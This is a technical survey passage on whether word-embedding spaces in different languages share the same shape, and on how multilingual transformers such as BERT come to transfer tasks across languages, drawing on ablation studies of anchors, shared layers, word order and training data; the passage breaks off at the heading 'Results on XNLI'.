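One way to compare the shapes of two spaces is to draw lines between nearest-neighbour words in each, discard the coordinates, and check whether the resulting graphs are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, did this for the ten most frequent English words on Wikipedia and their German translations. The English and German graphs were not isomorphic, and neither were the graphs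 for the ten most frequent nouns. With Spanish in place of German, only one of ten random samples of frequent nouns gave isomorphic graphs.

This is a strict test, because a tiny shift in the vectors can change which of two words is nearer and so alter the graph. It rules out an exact match, but methods such as that of Artetxe and colleagues need only an approximate one. Søgaard and colleagues therefore introduced a measure of degree, usually called eigenvector similarity. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever two words are joined, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with the number of lines at each word. The matrix $L=D-A$ is the graph's Laplacian, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ summarise how the graph is connected. The measure compares the largest $k$ eigenvalues of the two graphs:

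$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\lambda_{1,i}-\lambda_{2,i})^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of eigenvalues needed to reach 90% of the total, in whichever graph needs fewer. Three words joined in a row have the eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, and three joined in a triangle have 3, 3 and 0. In both cases $k=2$, so $\Delta=(3-3)^2+(1-3)^2=4$. Isomorphic graphs always have $\Delta=0$, but some graphs with different connections do too, so a low value doesn't prove that the shapes match.

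### Where the dictionary-free method collapsed

Søgaard and colleagues ran the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues on languages its inventors had not tried. They trained all the vectors with fastText, a version of skip-gram that also uses fragments of words. The table compares the adversarial method's precision at 1, in per cent, with that of a Procrustes map that uses identically spelled words as its dictionary.

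| Languages | Adversarial method | Identical words as dictionary | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

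$\Delta$ and the adversarial scores correlate with a strength of 0.89. Søgaard and colleagues suspected that word structure caused the weaker results for Finnish and Estonian, which have more than ten grammatical cases and therefore many forms of each noun. But the method worked fairly well for Hungarian, which also has more than ten cases.

The three scores near zero exaggerate the mismatch. Søgaard and colleagues report in a footnote that about one run in ten for Estonian, Finnish and Greek did as well as Turkish, depending on the random start. The column for identical words, which doesn't depend on a random start, correlates with $\Delta$ at only about 0.69 over the same eight pairs. Artetxe and colleagues' more robust search also found a third of the English-Finnish translations without a dictionary.

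The subject matter of the texts had an equally large effect. Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors on 1.1 million sentences each from Wikipedia, the proceedings of the European Parliament and medical documents. English and Spanish vectors aligned when both were trained on the same source, but accuracy was close to zero when the sources differed. The smaller sample also lowered the Wikipedia accuracy from about 81% to 47%.

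The training algorithm also affected accuracy. When the researchers trained the Spanish vectors with CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours rather than the neighbours from the word, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 0%. Changing the number of neighbouring words or the length of the fragments lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

To rule out a shortage of data, they tried a Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words, and the score was still zero. But the Finnish text came from the web and the English vectors presumably still came from Wikipedia, so the larger corpus also introduced a difference in subject matter, which weakens this control.

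### Gromov-Hausdorff distance and relational similarity

Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, measured distances instead of connections. The Hausdorff distance between two clouds of points is the largest gap between any point and its nearest neighbour in the other cloud:

$$\mathcal H(X,Y)=\max\Big\{\max_{x\in X}\min_{y\in Y}d(x,y),\ \max_{y\in Y}\min_{x\in X}d(x,y)\Big\}$$

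The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is the smallest value this can take over all rotations and reflections of the clouds. It is zero if an orthogonal map lays one cloud exactly over the other.

Computing it exactly is infeasible for thousands of words, so Patra and colleagues approximated it. The approximation can be pictured as growing a ball around every word and recording the radii at which separate clumps merge. They then paired the radii from the two languages as closely as possible and used the largest difference within any pair as the score. Draganov and Skiena (2024), in *The Shape of Word Embeddings*, point out that such a score is very sensitive to outliers. In their English vectors, the isolated token "U-" was enough to skew the result.

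For the 5,000 most frequent words, the distance was 0.17 between English and French, 0.18 between Russian and Ukrainian, 0.50 between English and Hindi and 0.92 between English and Korean. Patra and colleagues conclude that the match weakens as languages become more distantly related. The pattern is only rough, because English was slightly further from Swedish (0.46), another Germanic language, than from Russian (0.44). The correlation between the distance and the adversarial method's accuracy had a magnitude of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for the eigenvector measure on the same pairs.

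Like CKA, relational similarity compares one language's table of similarities with the other's, but it is simpler. Given a list of translation pairs, researchers compute the cosine between every two words in one language and do the same for their translations. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of cosines, so it is 1 when the relations match perfectly.

The measures detect different faults. Eigenvector similarity reflects differences in how words cluster, but not how far apart they are. Gromov-Hausdorff distance reflects the single worst discrepancy. Neither needs a dictionary, so both can give a good score to two spaces in which the wrong words occupy corresponding positions. Relational similarity would detect that error, but it averages over all pairs, so it can stay high when a few words are badly out of place.

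The early correlations with accuracy came from eight and ten language pairs. Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret is in the Spectra*, repeated the comparison on 556 pairs from three collections. The correlations shrank to between 0.33 and 0.53 for the eigenvector measure and between 0.28 and 0.50 for Gromov-Hausdorff distance. Their own measure, which compares how far each language's vectors spread along their main directions, reached 0.53 to 0.76. Adding linguistic information such as language family and grammar raised the correlation further, to as much as 0.93 on one collection. The measures of shape therefore miss something about the languages that affects translation.

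### Whether one map fits the whole space

A linear map, such as a rotation, applies the same transformation to every region of the space. Nakashole and Flauger (2018), in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, tested whether one such map is enough by fitting separate maps to separate regions. Each region contained the words whose cosine similarity to an anchor word, such as *multivitamins* or *dinosaur*, was at least 0.5.

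The English-German map fitted on the *multivitamins* region ranked the correct translation among its top ten candidates for 68% of test words from that region. In the *dinosaur* region, its score was 15%, compared with 77% for a map fitted on that region. The farther apart two regions were, the less similar their maps were.

That difference doesn't prove that the true map is non-linear. Words in one region point in similar directions, so they barely constrain how a map treats other directions, and two regional maps can differ even if one linear map would fit both regions. It is more informative to compare the regional maps with a single map trained on all the regions together. The regional maps did better in all seven regions for German, by between 2 and 29 points, but the single map did slightly better in three of seven for Swedish.

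The gaps between the single map and the regional maps were largest around names. Near *Copenhagen*, the single English-German map scored 39% and the regional one 67%. Near *Kristoffersen*, the English-Swedish figures were 24% and 57%. The words used around a name may depend more than those around other words on which people and places each language's texts discuss. Elsewhere, one linear map seems to be a fair approximation, although regional differences remain.

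### English against English

Comparing two sets of English vectors removes the difference in language. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, trained five algorithms on two separate samples of English Wikipedia, each with more than 400 million words. They tried to map each word in one set of vectors to the same word in another.

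The adversarial method succeeded for more than 99% of test words when both sets of word vectors came from the same algorithm, but it scored zero for every combination of different algorithms, even when both had learned from the same sample. A Procrustes map fitted on 5,000 known words scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in those cases, so a good rotation existed that the adversarial method did not find.

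The algorithms arrange their vectors differently. For instance, CBOW vectors lean strongly towards a common direction, whereas vectors from another algorithm, GloVe, are spread more evenly. The search still failed after the vectors were centred and given equal length. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the differences between the algorithms create many local optima (poor solutions that no small change to the map improves) and that the search gets stuck in one of them. Whatever the cause, the adversarial method's failure is weak evidence that two languages' vector spaces have different shapes.

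### Too little text and too little training

Languages that differ most from English often have small Wikipedias, so a comparison across languages can confuse the effects of grammar with the effects of having little text. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, separated the two effects by limiting the amount of training text for languages that have plenty. They trained fastText vectors on samples of Spanish Wikipedia ranging from 10,000 to 15 million sentences and mapped English vectors onto them with a dictionary of 1,000 or 5,000 words. A sample of 50,000 sentences has about 1.3 million words, roughly as many as the Amharic or Yoruba Wikipedia.

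Both translation accuracy and relational similarity rose with the amount of text. Accuracy for frequent words levelled off at one to two million sentences, but accuracy for rarer words kept improving up to about ten million. Experiments with Arabic and Japanese showed the same pattern.

Training time had a similar effect. Vulić and colleagues took snapshots of the vectors during training and found that relational similarity kept rising even after translation accuracy had levelled off. They guess that random fluctuations late in training push the vectors towards more typical solutions, which are more likely to match across languages. Even with full training on all the text, relational similarity between English and Spanish reached only 0.65 for frequent words and 0.56 for rare ones.

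The other measures support this less clearly. As the Spanish training text grew from 100 million to 6 billion words, the Gromov-Hausdorff distance for frequent words fell from 0.22 to 0.15, but the eigenvector measure worsened slightly, from 6.5 to 7.0. The eigenvector measure also depends heavily on how the vectors are prepared. For the same fully trained vectors, it was 7.0 with centring and scaling and 411 without them.

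The most persuasive control again used English on both sides. Vulić and colleagues mapped English vectors that were partly trained, or trained on a small corpus, onto fully trained ones from the same algorithm. Scores for matching each word to itself became perfect only after 400 million words of training for frequent words and 600 million for rare ones. If grammar were the only obstacle, the scores should have been perfect from the start. When corpus size varied instead, perfect scores took one million sentences for frequent words and five million for rare ones, more than most small-language Wikipedias contain.

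They then compared languages from the same regions while equalising one factor after another. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the two languages when mapped from English. Accuracy is the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a word scores 1 if its correct translation comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. The last column uses text in which software has reduced words to their basic forms, removing most inflection.

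| Languages compared | Full Wikipedias | Equal amounts of text | Similar topics too | Inflection removed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Galician | 0.068 | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.023 |
| Spanish and Basque | 0.291 | 0.251 | 0.243 | 0.129 |
| Spanish and Quechua | 0.506 | −0.017 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| Bengali and Tamil | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.131 | 0.121 |

Vulić and colleagues conclude that the variation between language pairs comes mostly from the amount of text and the training. The Galician figures fit this conclusion well. The Quechua result is less informative, because the gap vanishes only when the Spanish score falls from 0.572 to 0.037 with equal samples of just 409,000 words. So little text ruins the match for any language, and how well Quechua would align with more text remains unknown.

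Most of the reduction in the gap between Spanish and Basque comes from removing inflection, which lowers the Spanish score from 0.663 to 0.533 but barely changes the Basque one. The gap between Bengali and Tamil hardly narrows.

### Traces of language history

If differences in shape came only from poor training, they should not correlate with how closely languages are related. Draganov and Skiena tested this with fastText vectors for 81 Indo-European languages, using no translations or spellings. They grew balls around the vectors of each language's 10,000 most frequent words and recorded when clumps merged and when loops and hollows opened and closed. They then built family trees from the differences between these records and compared them with a standard tree of the languages.

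Draganov and Skiena tried 864 combinations of settings and tree comparisons. In 484 of them, the reconstructed tree was closer to the standard one than at least 95% of trees with shuffled language names. Chance would produce about 43, although the combinations overlap too much to count as independent tests. The reconstructed trees were still imprecise, and Draganov and Skiena describe the signal as "somewhat weak".

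Related languages may also have Wikipedias of similar size and content, which could produce some of the same pattern. The results were strongest for the 50 languages with the most articles, rather than for all 81, so the smallest and worst-trained vocabularies probably don't explain all of it.

### Training vectors to match

If a mismatch arises during training, a different training procedure should reduce it. *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2019) compared two procedures on the same parallel sentences. One trained vectors for each language separately and mapped the results without a dictionary. The other trained vectors for both languages together, using a form of skip-gram in which each word predicts the neighbours of its translation as well as its own.

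| Language paired with English | $\Delta$, separate training | $\Delta$, joint training | Precision at 1, separate | Precision at 1, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39.4 | 32.8 | 66.4 | 70.4 |
| Spanish | 47.8 | 31.2 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Italian | 43.9 | 26.5 | 67.2 | 71.8 |
| Finnish | 115.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 68.3 |

Joint training almost eliminated Finnish's disadvantage, so nothing in the language prevents its vectors from having nearly the same shape as English vectors. This doesn't show that they would take that shape when trained separately, because joint training needs known translations and pulls them towards the same positions, which produces common coordinates as well as a common shape. Finnish also had much less text than the other languages, which probably contributed to its poor result with separate training.

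*IsoVec* needs less supervision. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, kept a set of English vectors fixed and trained those of another language with a combined objective:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\beta)\,\mathcal L_{\text{skip-gram}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{isomorphism}}$$

The second term penalises differences in shape from the English space, and $\beta$ sets its weight. In the most successful version, words in a dictionary start from the vectors of their English translations, and the penalty is the distance remaining between translations after the best rotation. With small news corpora, precision at 1 rose from 15.2% to 16.9% for Bengali, from 14.4% to 17.1% for Ukrainian and from 11.6% to 11.8% for Tamil.

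The gains were larger when the training conditions didn't match. With English vectors from web text and a different implementation of skip-gram, mapping without a dictionary found no correct translations in any of the three languages. Marchisio and colleagues added a penalty that compares only the sorted similarities among each language's 2,000 most frequent words, which raised the scores to 13.5%, 13.1% and 6.8%, still without a dictionary.

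A better shape score did not always mean better translation. A version that directly rewarded relational similarity raised Tamil's score from 0.27 to 0.47, but translation precision fell from 11.6% to 10.3%. Across the supervised runs for Ukrainian and Tamil, higher relational similarity went with lower accuracy. So small differences in these measures are a poor guide to which of two spaces will align better.

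### The shares of language, data and algorithm

The choice of algorithm explains little of the mismatch found with a dictionary-based map. In English it lowered the map's score by at most about three points, and in the small corpora of Marchisio and colleagues a change of implementation lowered it by two or three. The algorithm has a large effect on the dictionary-free search, which can fail completely even when a good rotation exists.

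Data matter much more, and for the smallest languages they probably matter most, since even two English spaces don't match perfectly when trained on so little text. Differences in subject matter make the match worse. When Marchisio and colleagues combined web text with the change of implementation, their dictionary-based scores fell by three to five points, a large loss from starting scores of 12% to 15%.

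The share of the gap in translation accuracy that is due to language varies with the pair. Equalising the amount and topics of the text removes the whole gap for Spanish and Galician, but only about a sixth of it for Spanish and Basque and a seventh for Bengali and Tamil. Removing inflection removes another two fifths of the Basque gap, leaving a little under half. Translation accuracy is only an indirect measure of shape, but these results suggest that a shortage of text explains most of the mismatch between closely related languages, while a substantial part of the mismatch between languages with very different grammar would persist with larger corpora.

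## Bilingual transformers trained with shared parts removed

In 2019, researchers found that multilingual BERT could transfer a task from one language to another, although nothing in its training indicated which words or sentences were translations of each other. Google had trained this transformer by masked prediction on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. It has 12 layers and a single vocabulary of about 120,000 word pieces, and its input does not include a language label.

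Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested multilingual BERT on five tasks across 39 languages. After fine-tuning on English XNLI examples, it scored 82.1% in English, 73.8% in French, 69.3% in Chinese and 50.4% in Swahili. Its average over XNLI's 15 languages was 66.3%, not far below the 70.2% scored by Artetxe and Schwenk's encoder, which was trained on millions of translated sentence pairs.

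Transfer also worked between scripts. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) trained multilingual BERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script. The model then labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, though it had seen no labelled words in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. When trained on English instead, it labelled 87% of words correctly in Bulgarian but only 49% in Japanese, which orders subject, verb and object differently from English.

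A similar shape alone would not produce these results, because the researchers reused each classifier without refitting it. Pires and colleagues also checked the coordinates directly. They took 5,000 sentence pairs and computed the average difference between the German and English vectors at each layer:

$$\bar v_{EN\to DE}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(v_{DE_i}-v_{EN_i}\right)$$

They then added this vector to each English sentence's embedding and looked for the nearest German sentence. It was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers. The two languages' embeddings therefore differ largely by a roughly constant offset, and no rotation is needed to align them. Languages are still easy to tell apart, since Wu and Dredze could identify which of 99 languages a text was in with about 96% accuracy from every layer they tested.

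### Shared word pieces as anchors

Strings such as numerals and web addresses occur in every language, and each has only one vector in the embedding layer, whether the text is in English or German. Pires and colleagues proposed that this moves the words around these strings towards a shared space too, and that the effect spreads from those words to others until the languages' embeddings are close together.

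The evidence for these anchors was mixed. Wu and Dredze measured what share of the word pieces in each language's test data had also appeared in the English training data. The correlation between this share and accuracy was above 0.5 in four of the five tasks, all but XNLI. But related languages share grammar as well as word pieces, so the correlation can't separate their effects.

Pires and colleagues tested name recognition in 16 languages. An English-only BERT scored near zero on languages in other scripts, whereas multilingual BERT scored between 40% and 70% even when the names in the two languages had almost no word pieces in common. Multilingual BERT was therefore doing more than recognising word pieces from the English examples. This doesn't rule out anchors, because the Wikipedias in those languages still share numerals and web addresses.

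### Removing anchors, embeddings and layers

Shijie Wu and a larger group of colleagues tested the explanation by training new models with some of the shared parts removed. They paired English separately with French, Russian and Chinese, trained an eight-layer transformer on each pair's Wikipedias, and fine-tuned each model on English examples for XNLI, name recognition and parsing. The table gives XNLI accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores about 33%.

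| What the two languages share | French | Russian | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with the usual anchors | 74.0 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 70.3 |
| Everything, with extra anchors | 74.0 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 72.0 |
| All layers, but no anchors | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| Layers 1–8, separate embeddings | 72.7 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| Layers 4–8, separate embeddings | 69.2 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 62.4 |
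| Layers 7–8, separate embeddings | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 | 40.6 |

Wu and colleagues removed the anchors by attaching a language prefix to every vocabulary entry, so that *Paris* in English and *Paris* in French became unrelated symbols. Performance fell by only 1.2 percentage points on XNLI, about one point in parsing and 2.5 in name recognition. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated how much anchors contribute.

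The extra anchors were made by replacing some words in the training text with translations from bilingual dictionaries. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points for Chinese and 1.7 for Russian, but not at all for French, which already shares many strings with English. The added anchors are known translations, so they give the model information that ordinary anchors do not.

Separating the embeddings did more damage than removing the anchors, especially for Chinese. Each language received its own word vectors, position vectors (which encode a token's place in the sequence) and prediction layer. The random words that replace some tokens during masked training also came only from the same language. Wu and colleagues attributed the extra damage to the separate prediction layers, but their ablation made all these changes at once, so it doesn't isolate the layers' effect.

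Separating the lower layers caused the largest loss. With the embeddings and the bottom six layers separate, Chinese and Russian fell to about chance. The paper describes transfer in this condition as random, but French still scored 51.6%. In name recognition, French still scored 56.5, while Chinese fell to 1.0. The two layers still shared are apparently enough for partial alignment between closely related languages. When only the six layers were separate and the embeddings stayed shared, French reached 61.9% and Chinese 37.4%.

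Part of the fall may have come from fine-tuning, because Wu and colleagues froze the language-specific layers while training the model on the English task. In the most extreme condition, only two transformer layers could adapt to the task. Their main results don't include English accuracy, which would show how much the freezing hurt performance. The freezing can't explain the gap between French and Chinese, though, since it applied to both.

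A mismatch in subject matter did little harm by comparison. Replacing the French, Russian and Chinese Wikipedias with general web text lowered the XNLI average by 1.4 points and named-entity recognition by about six points. Such mismatches had reduced the accuracy of mapping word vectors without a dictionary almost to zero.

### How shared layers could align two languages

Two separately trained models can use any orientation for their vectors, and shared layers take away much of that freedom. A transformer layer multiplies each incoming vector $h$ by weight matrices such as $W$. Suppose that a rotation $R$ turns every French vector entering the layer. If French has a layer of its own, replacing $W$ with $WR^\top$ leaves the result unchanged:

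$$(WR^\top)(Rh)=Wh$$

French and English vectors can then lie at any angle to each other. But if both languages pass through the same layer, this replacement would spoil the result for English. Either the French input vectors must use the same directions as the English ones, or the layer needs extra weights to process French separately.

Wu and colleagues hypothesise that limited capacity favours the first option. They propose that the representations of different languages have similar shapes, so a model can save capacity by aligning them and processing them with the same weights.

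Several ablations fit this account. Transfer weakened as the languages shared fewer layers. It still occurred without anchors, so shared strings can't be the only thing that aligns the languages. More distant languages also lost more transfer, as one would expect if the shapes of their embedding spaces match less closely. The same paper's comparison of separately trained monolingual models supports the assumption that these shapes are similar.

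The part about capacity remained untested because Wu and colleagues never varied the model's width or depth on its own. Giving each language its own layers increases the total number of parameters, so sharing and capacity changed together. No ablation altered the structure of one language while keeping its vocabulary and subject matter the same.

### Fake-English, word order and depth

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, controlled for vocabulary by shifting the code of every English character by a large constant. The resulting language, which they called Fake-English, has the grammar and statistics of English but shares no word pieces with any other language. They then trained bilingual versions of BERT.

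XNLI accuracy in Spanish was 72.3% after fine-tuning on English and 70.9% after fine-tuning on Fake-English. The figures were 60.1% and 59.6% for Hindi, and 66.4% and 65.7% for Russian. A model fine-tuned on Fake-English scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in ordinary English, so transfer between two languages with identical structure was almost perfect.

K and colleagues concluded that transfer depends on "structural similarity", meaning every property of a language that doesn't depend on its script. To narrow this down, they shuffled the words within each training sentence. With the heaviest shuffling, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. The score for name recognition in Hindi fell from 62.9 to 2.9. They shuffled both languages but left the task examples in their normal order, so some of the loss probably comes from a poorer model of each language,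 not just a poorer match between the two.

In another test, K and colleagues kept only word frequencies by replacing the Spanish, Hindi or Russian text with random words, drawn as often as they occur in the real language. Accuracy was then between 34% and 36%, close to chance. Since the shuffled sentences still supported some transfer, co-occurrence (which words appear together) must contribute something beyond frequency and order. Static word vectors are also learned from co-occurrence.

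Among models with roughly 136 million parameters each, a one-layer model scored 66.6% in Fake-English and 45.0% in Russian, a gap of 21.6 points. The gap was 13.3 points with 12 layers and 11.3 with 24. The number of attention heads, the parallel units through which a layer combines information from different tokens, made little difference.

The results for model size don't support a simple version of the capacity hypothesis, which predicts that small models should transfer best because limited capacity forces them to share representations across languages. With 12 layers, the gap between Fake-English and Russian was 18.9 points at 4 million parameters, 13.3 at 133 million and 14.2 at 283 million. However, small models are worse at the task in any language, and even the largest may not have had spare capacity when trained on two large bodies of text.

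A further experiment suggests that transfer can be good even when alignment is imperfect. K and colleagues gave the models XNLI items with the premise in Fake-English and the hypothesis in the other language. Accuracy was 57.9% for Spanish and 45.7% for Hindi, compared with 70.9% and 59.6% when both sentences were in the same language. If translations had interchangeable vectors, mixing the languages should have made little difference. K and colleagues suggest that the model may decide partly by matching words or phrases between the two sentences, which would be harder across languages.

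### Spare capacity and position vectors

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested the capacity hypothesis more directly. They trained a very small BERT, with 64 numbers per token, on 17,000 sentences of the New Testament in English and Fake-English. They averaged its accuracy on word translation and sentence retrieval, each measured at the embedding layer and at layer 8. This average measures coordinate alignment because they compared the vectors without fitting a map.

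| Change to the model or text | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 |
| Separate special tokens, such as the mask marker | 0.66 |
| No random replacement words | 0.68 |
| All three changes | 0.12 |
| Much larger model | 0.58 |
| Much larger model, separate position vectors | 0.01 |
| Much larger model, all three changes | 0.00 |
| Reversed word order in Fake-English | 0.01 |
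| Different half of the text for each language | 0.25 |

The larger model, with 768 numbers per token, has far more capacity than such a small text requires. On its own, the extra capacity lowered the score only from 0.70 to 0.58. When the languages also had separate position vectors, it lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.01. Extra capacity therefore seems to matter most when the languages share few parts of the model. Dufter and Schütze also used a lower learning rate for the larger model, which may account for some of the difference.

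Small models with almost no alignment between languages predicted masked words in their training text nearly as well as the unchanged model, so any room saved by overlaying the languages must have been modest in this setting. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9 on the training text for the unchanged model, 10 with all three changes, and 11 with reversed word order.

The result for reversed word order is the clearest evidence that matching statistics are not enough. Reversed Fake-English has the same words as English, with the same frequencies and neighbours, but in the opposite order. Dufter and Schütze suspect that the position vectors are responsible. The first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of its reversed counterpart, whose position number depends on the sentence's length, so a consistent correspondence is hard for the model to learn.

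Some of the tests were repeated on Wikipedia text in English, German and Hindi. The unchanged model's zero-shot accuracy on XNLI was 57% in German and 45% in Hindi. Reversing the German text lowered German accuracy to 41%, while Hindi accuracy was nearly the same at 46%. The three changes to the model lowered accuracy to 37% in German and 38% in Hindi, while English stayed at about 75%.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the 65.7% average that Wu and colleagues obtained with separate embeddings, since their models also had separate position vectors and special tokens and were trained without replacement words from the other language. The amount of training may explain the difference. Dufter and Schütze found that alignment appeared late, after most of the improvement in word prediction, and even their unchanged model was much weaker than Wu and colleagues' models.

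Dufter and Schütze also tried to improve alignment by mapping the languages' static word vectors onto each other with the dictionary-free method of Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, then sometimes replacing a masked word with one of its nearest neighbours in another language. This raised transfer to 61% in German and 54% in Hindi.

### When word order and vocabulary both differ

K and colleagues found that shared word pieces hardly matter, but their Fake-English keeps English word order. In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) changed script and word order separately and together. They made altered versions of English, French, Arabic and Hindi, and compared transfer to each version with fine-tuning on it directly.

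For English on XNLI, changing only the script lowered the score by about two points and reversing only the word order lowered it by about three, but doing both lowered it by 19. On part-of-speech labelling, a new script combined with random word order scored over 40 points lower than random word order alone. Shared vocabulary and shared word order can partly substitute for each other, so a test that removes only one will underestimate its importance.

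The penalty was much smaller with more realistic changes to word order. When Deshpande and colleagues rearranged English sentences to follow French syntax, also changing the script made transfer only one to six points worse, depending on the task. This may be why removing anchors between real languages reduced transfer so little in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Deshpande and colleagues also found that alignment between the two languages' token embeddings correlated with transfer.

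### Identical languages that stay apart

The later experiments use models that predict the next word. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) duplicated the English vocabulary to create two "cloned" languages with no tokens in common. They randomly assigned each text to one of the two clones and trained a model with 85 million parameters (excluding embeddings) on the mixture.

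The clones have exactly the same structure, so a model could treat them as one language, but a model trained on equal amounts of each did not. The average cosine similarity between corresponding token embeddings was 0.02, which is almost no alignment. Perplexity was 26.1, compared with 21.9 for a model trained on all the text as ordinary English and 25.3 for one trained on only half of it. Overlaying the languages would have brought a large benefit, but training did not lead to that solution. Two languages can therefore have matching structure and pass through the same layers without their representations becoming aligned.

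An unequal mixture, with 90% of the text in the first clone, worked better. The similarity of corresponding embeddings rose to 0.28, and the model's perplexity on the rarer clone was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained only on the same amount of text in that clone. Schäfer and colleagues also compared the updates that equivalent texts in the two clones would make to the model. The cosine similarity of these updates was 0.53 with the unequal mixture and 0.07 with the equal one, so learning from one clone was more likely to help with the other when the mixture was unequal.

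With ten clones in equal amounts, the model did as well in each as a monolingual model trained on about 1.7 times as much text. Schäfer and colleagues think the model shared more because it had to represent so many languages, which fits the capacity hypothesis. But the benefit of an unequal mixture grew with larger models and longer training, so limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. In real languages, they found that rarer ones benefit from more common ones, but the evidence that imbalance itself causes the sharing was inconclusive.

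### Anchors in next-word models

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, got a very different result on anchors than Wu and colleagues did. They trained 24 next-word models, pairing English with six languages and controlling which tokens each pair shared. Some shared tokens have similar meanings in both languages, such as *actor* in English and Spanish. Others are false friends, such as *pie*, which means "foot" in Spanish. The table gives XNLI accuracy in the second language after fine-tuning on English.

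| Language | All shared tokens | Only similar meanings | Only dissimilar meanings | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

English accuracy stayed between 75% and 79% throughout, so the models without shared tokens had learned the task. They failed to apply it in the other language, where most scored close to chance. Word order can't explain the failure, because it is mostly the same in Spanish and English.

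False friends, the shared tokens with dissimilar meanings, were surprisingly useful. In the models for Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili that shared only these tokens, their vectors were closer across the languages than those of tokens with similar meanings. Transfer was still well above that of the models with no shared tokens. A shared token may therefore help without being a correct translation, perhaps because any common vector limits how far one language's vectors can be rotated relative to the other's. False friends also make up as much as 80% of the text, compared with 10% to 20% for tokens with similar meanings.

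Even in models trained without shared tokens, words with similar meanings in the two languages had somewhat more similar vectors than words with different meanings. The effect was much weaker than in models with all shared tokens, and in most languages it supported almost no transfer.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) found a similar dependence in grammar. It trained models on one language and then another, and examined whether a preference for grammatical rules based on sentence structure carried over. Transfer was reliable with full vocabulary overlap and almost disappeared with none. With a small shared vocabulary, transfer from English to a second version of English was initially as weak as with no overlap, but caught up with the full-overlap condition later in training.

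Masked models transferred well without shared vocabulary in the studies of K and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, while next-word models largely failed to in the later studies. One possible reason is that masked training adds anchors between the languages. About 12% of all tokens become the same mask marker in both languages, and a few become random words from the other language. These links can't be the full explanation, because Wu and colleagues' models with separate embeddings lacked them and still averaged 65.7%. Seeing the words on both sides of a gap may also make corresponding words easier to align, but none of these studies changed only the training objective.

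Too little training may also explain the near-chance transfer scores that Kallini and colleagues found without shared tokens. Alignment came late in Dufter and Schütze's models, and Kallini and colleagues leave open whether longer training would improve transfer. Their scores therefore show that alignment can fail under ordinary training conditions, but not that a next-word model needs shared tokens to align two languages.

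## An English transformer given the vocabulary of another language

The bilingual models above processed both languages during training, so their shared layers could adapt to both. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, ruled this out by training the layers on English alone and adding the second language afterwards. Their method has four steps:

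1. Train a transformer like BERT on English Wikipedia.
2. Freeze its layers and learn token vectors from scratch for 32,000 word pieces of a second language. The training task stays the same, but the text is now that language's Wikipedia.
3. Return to the English token vectors, freeze them, and fine-tune the layers on labelled English examples of a task.
4. Swap in the second language's token vectors and test the model in that language, with no further training.

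The two languages share no word pieces, only special tokens such as the mask marker. Each new token has the same vector in every context, so the layers trained only on English must compute anything that depends on context, such as which noun a verb belongs to. If those layers work for Swahili or Chinese, what they compute is not specific to English.

### Results on XNLI

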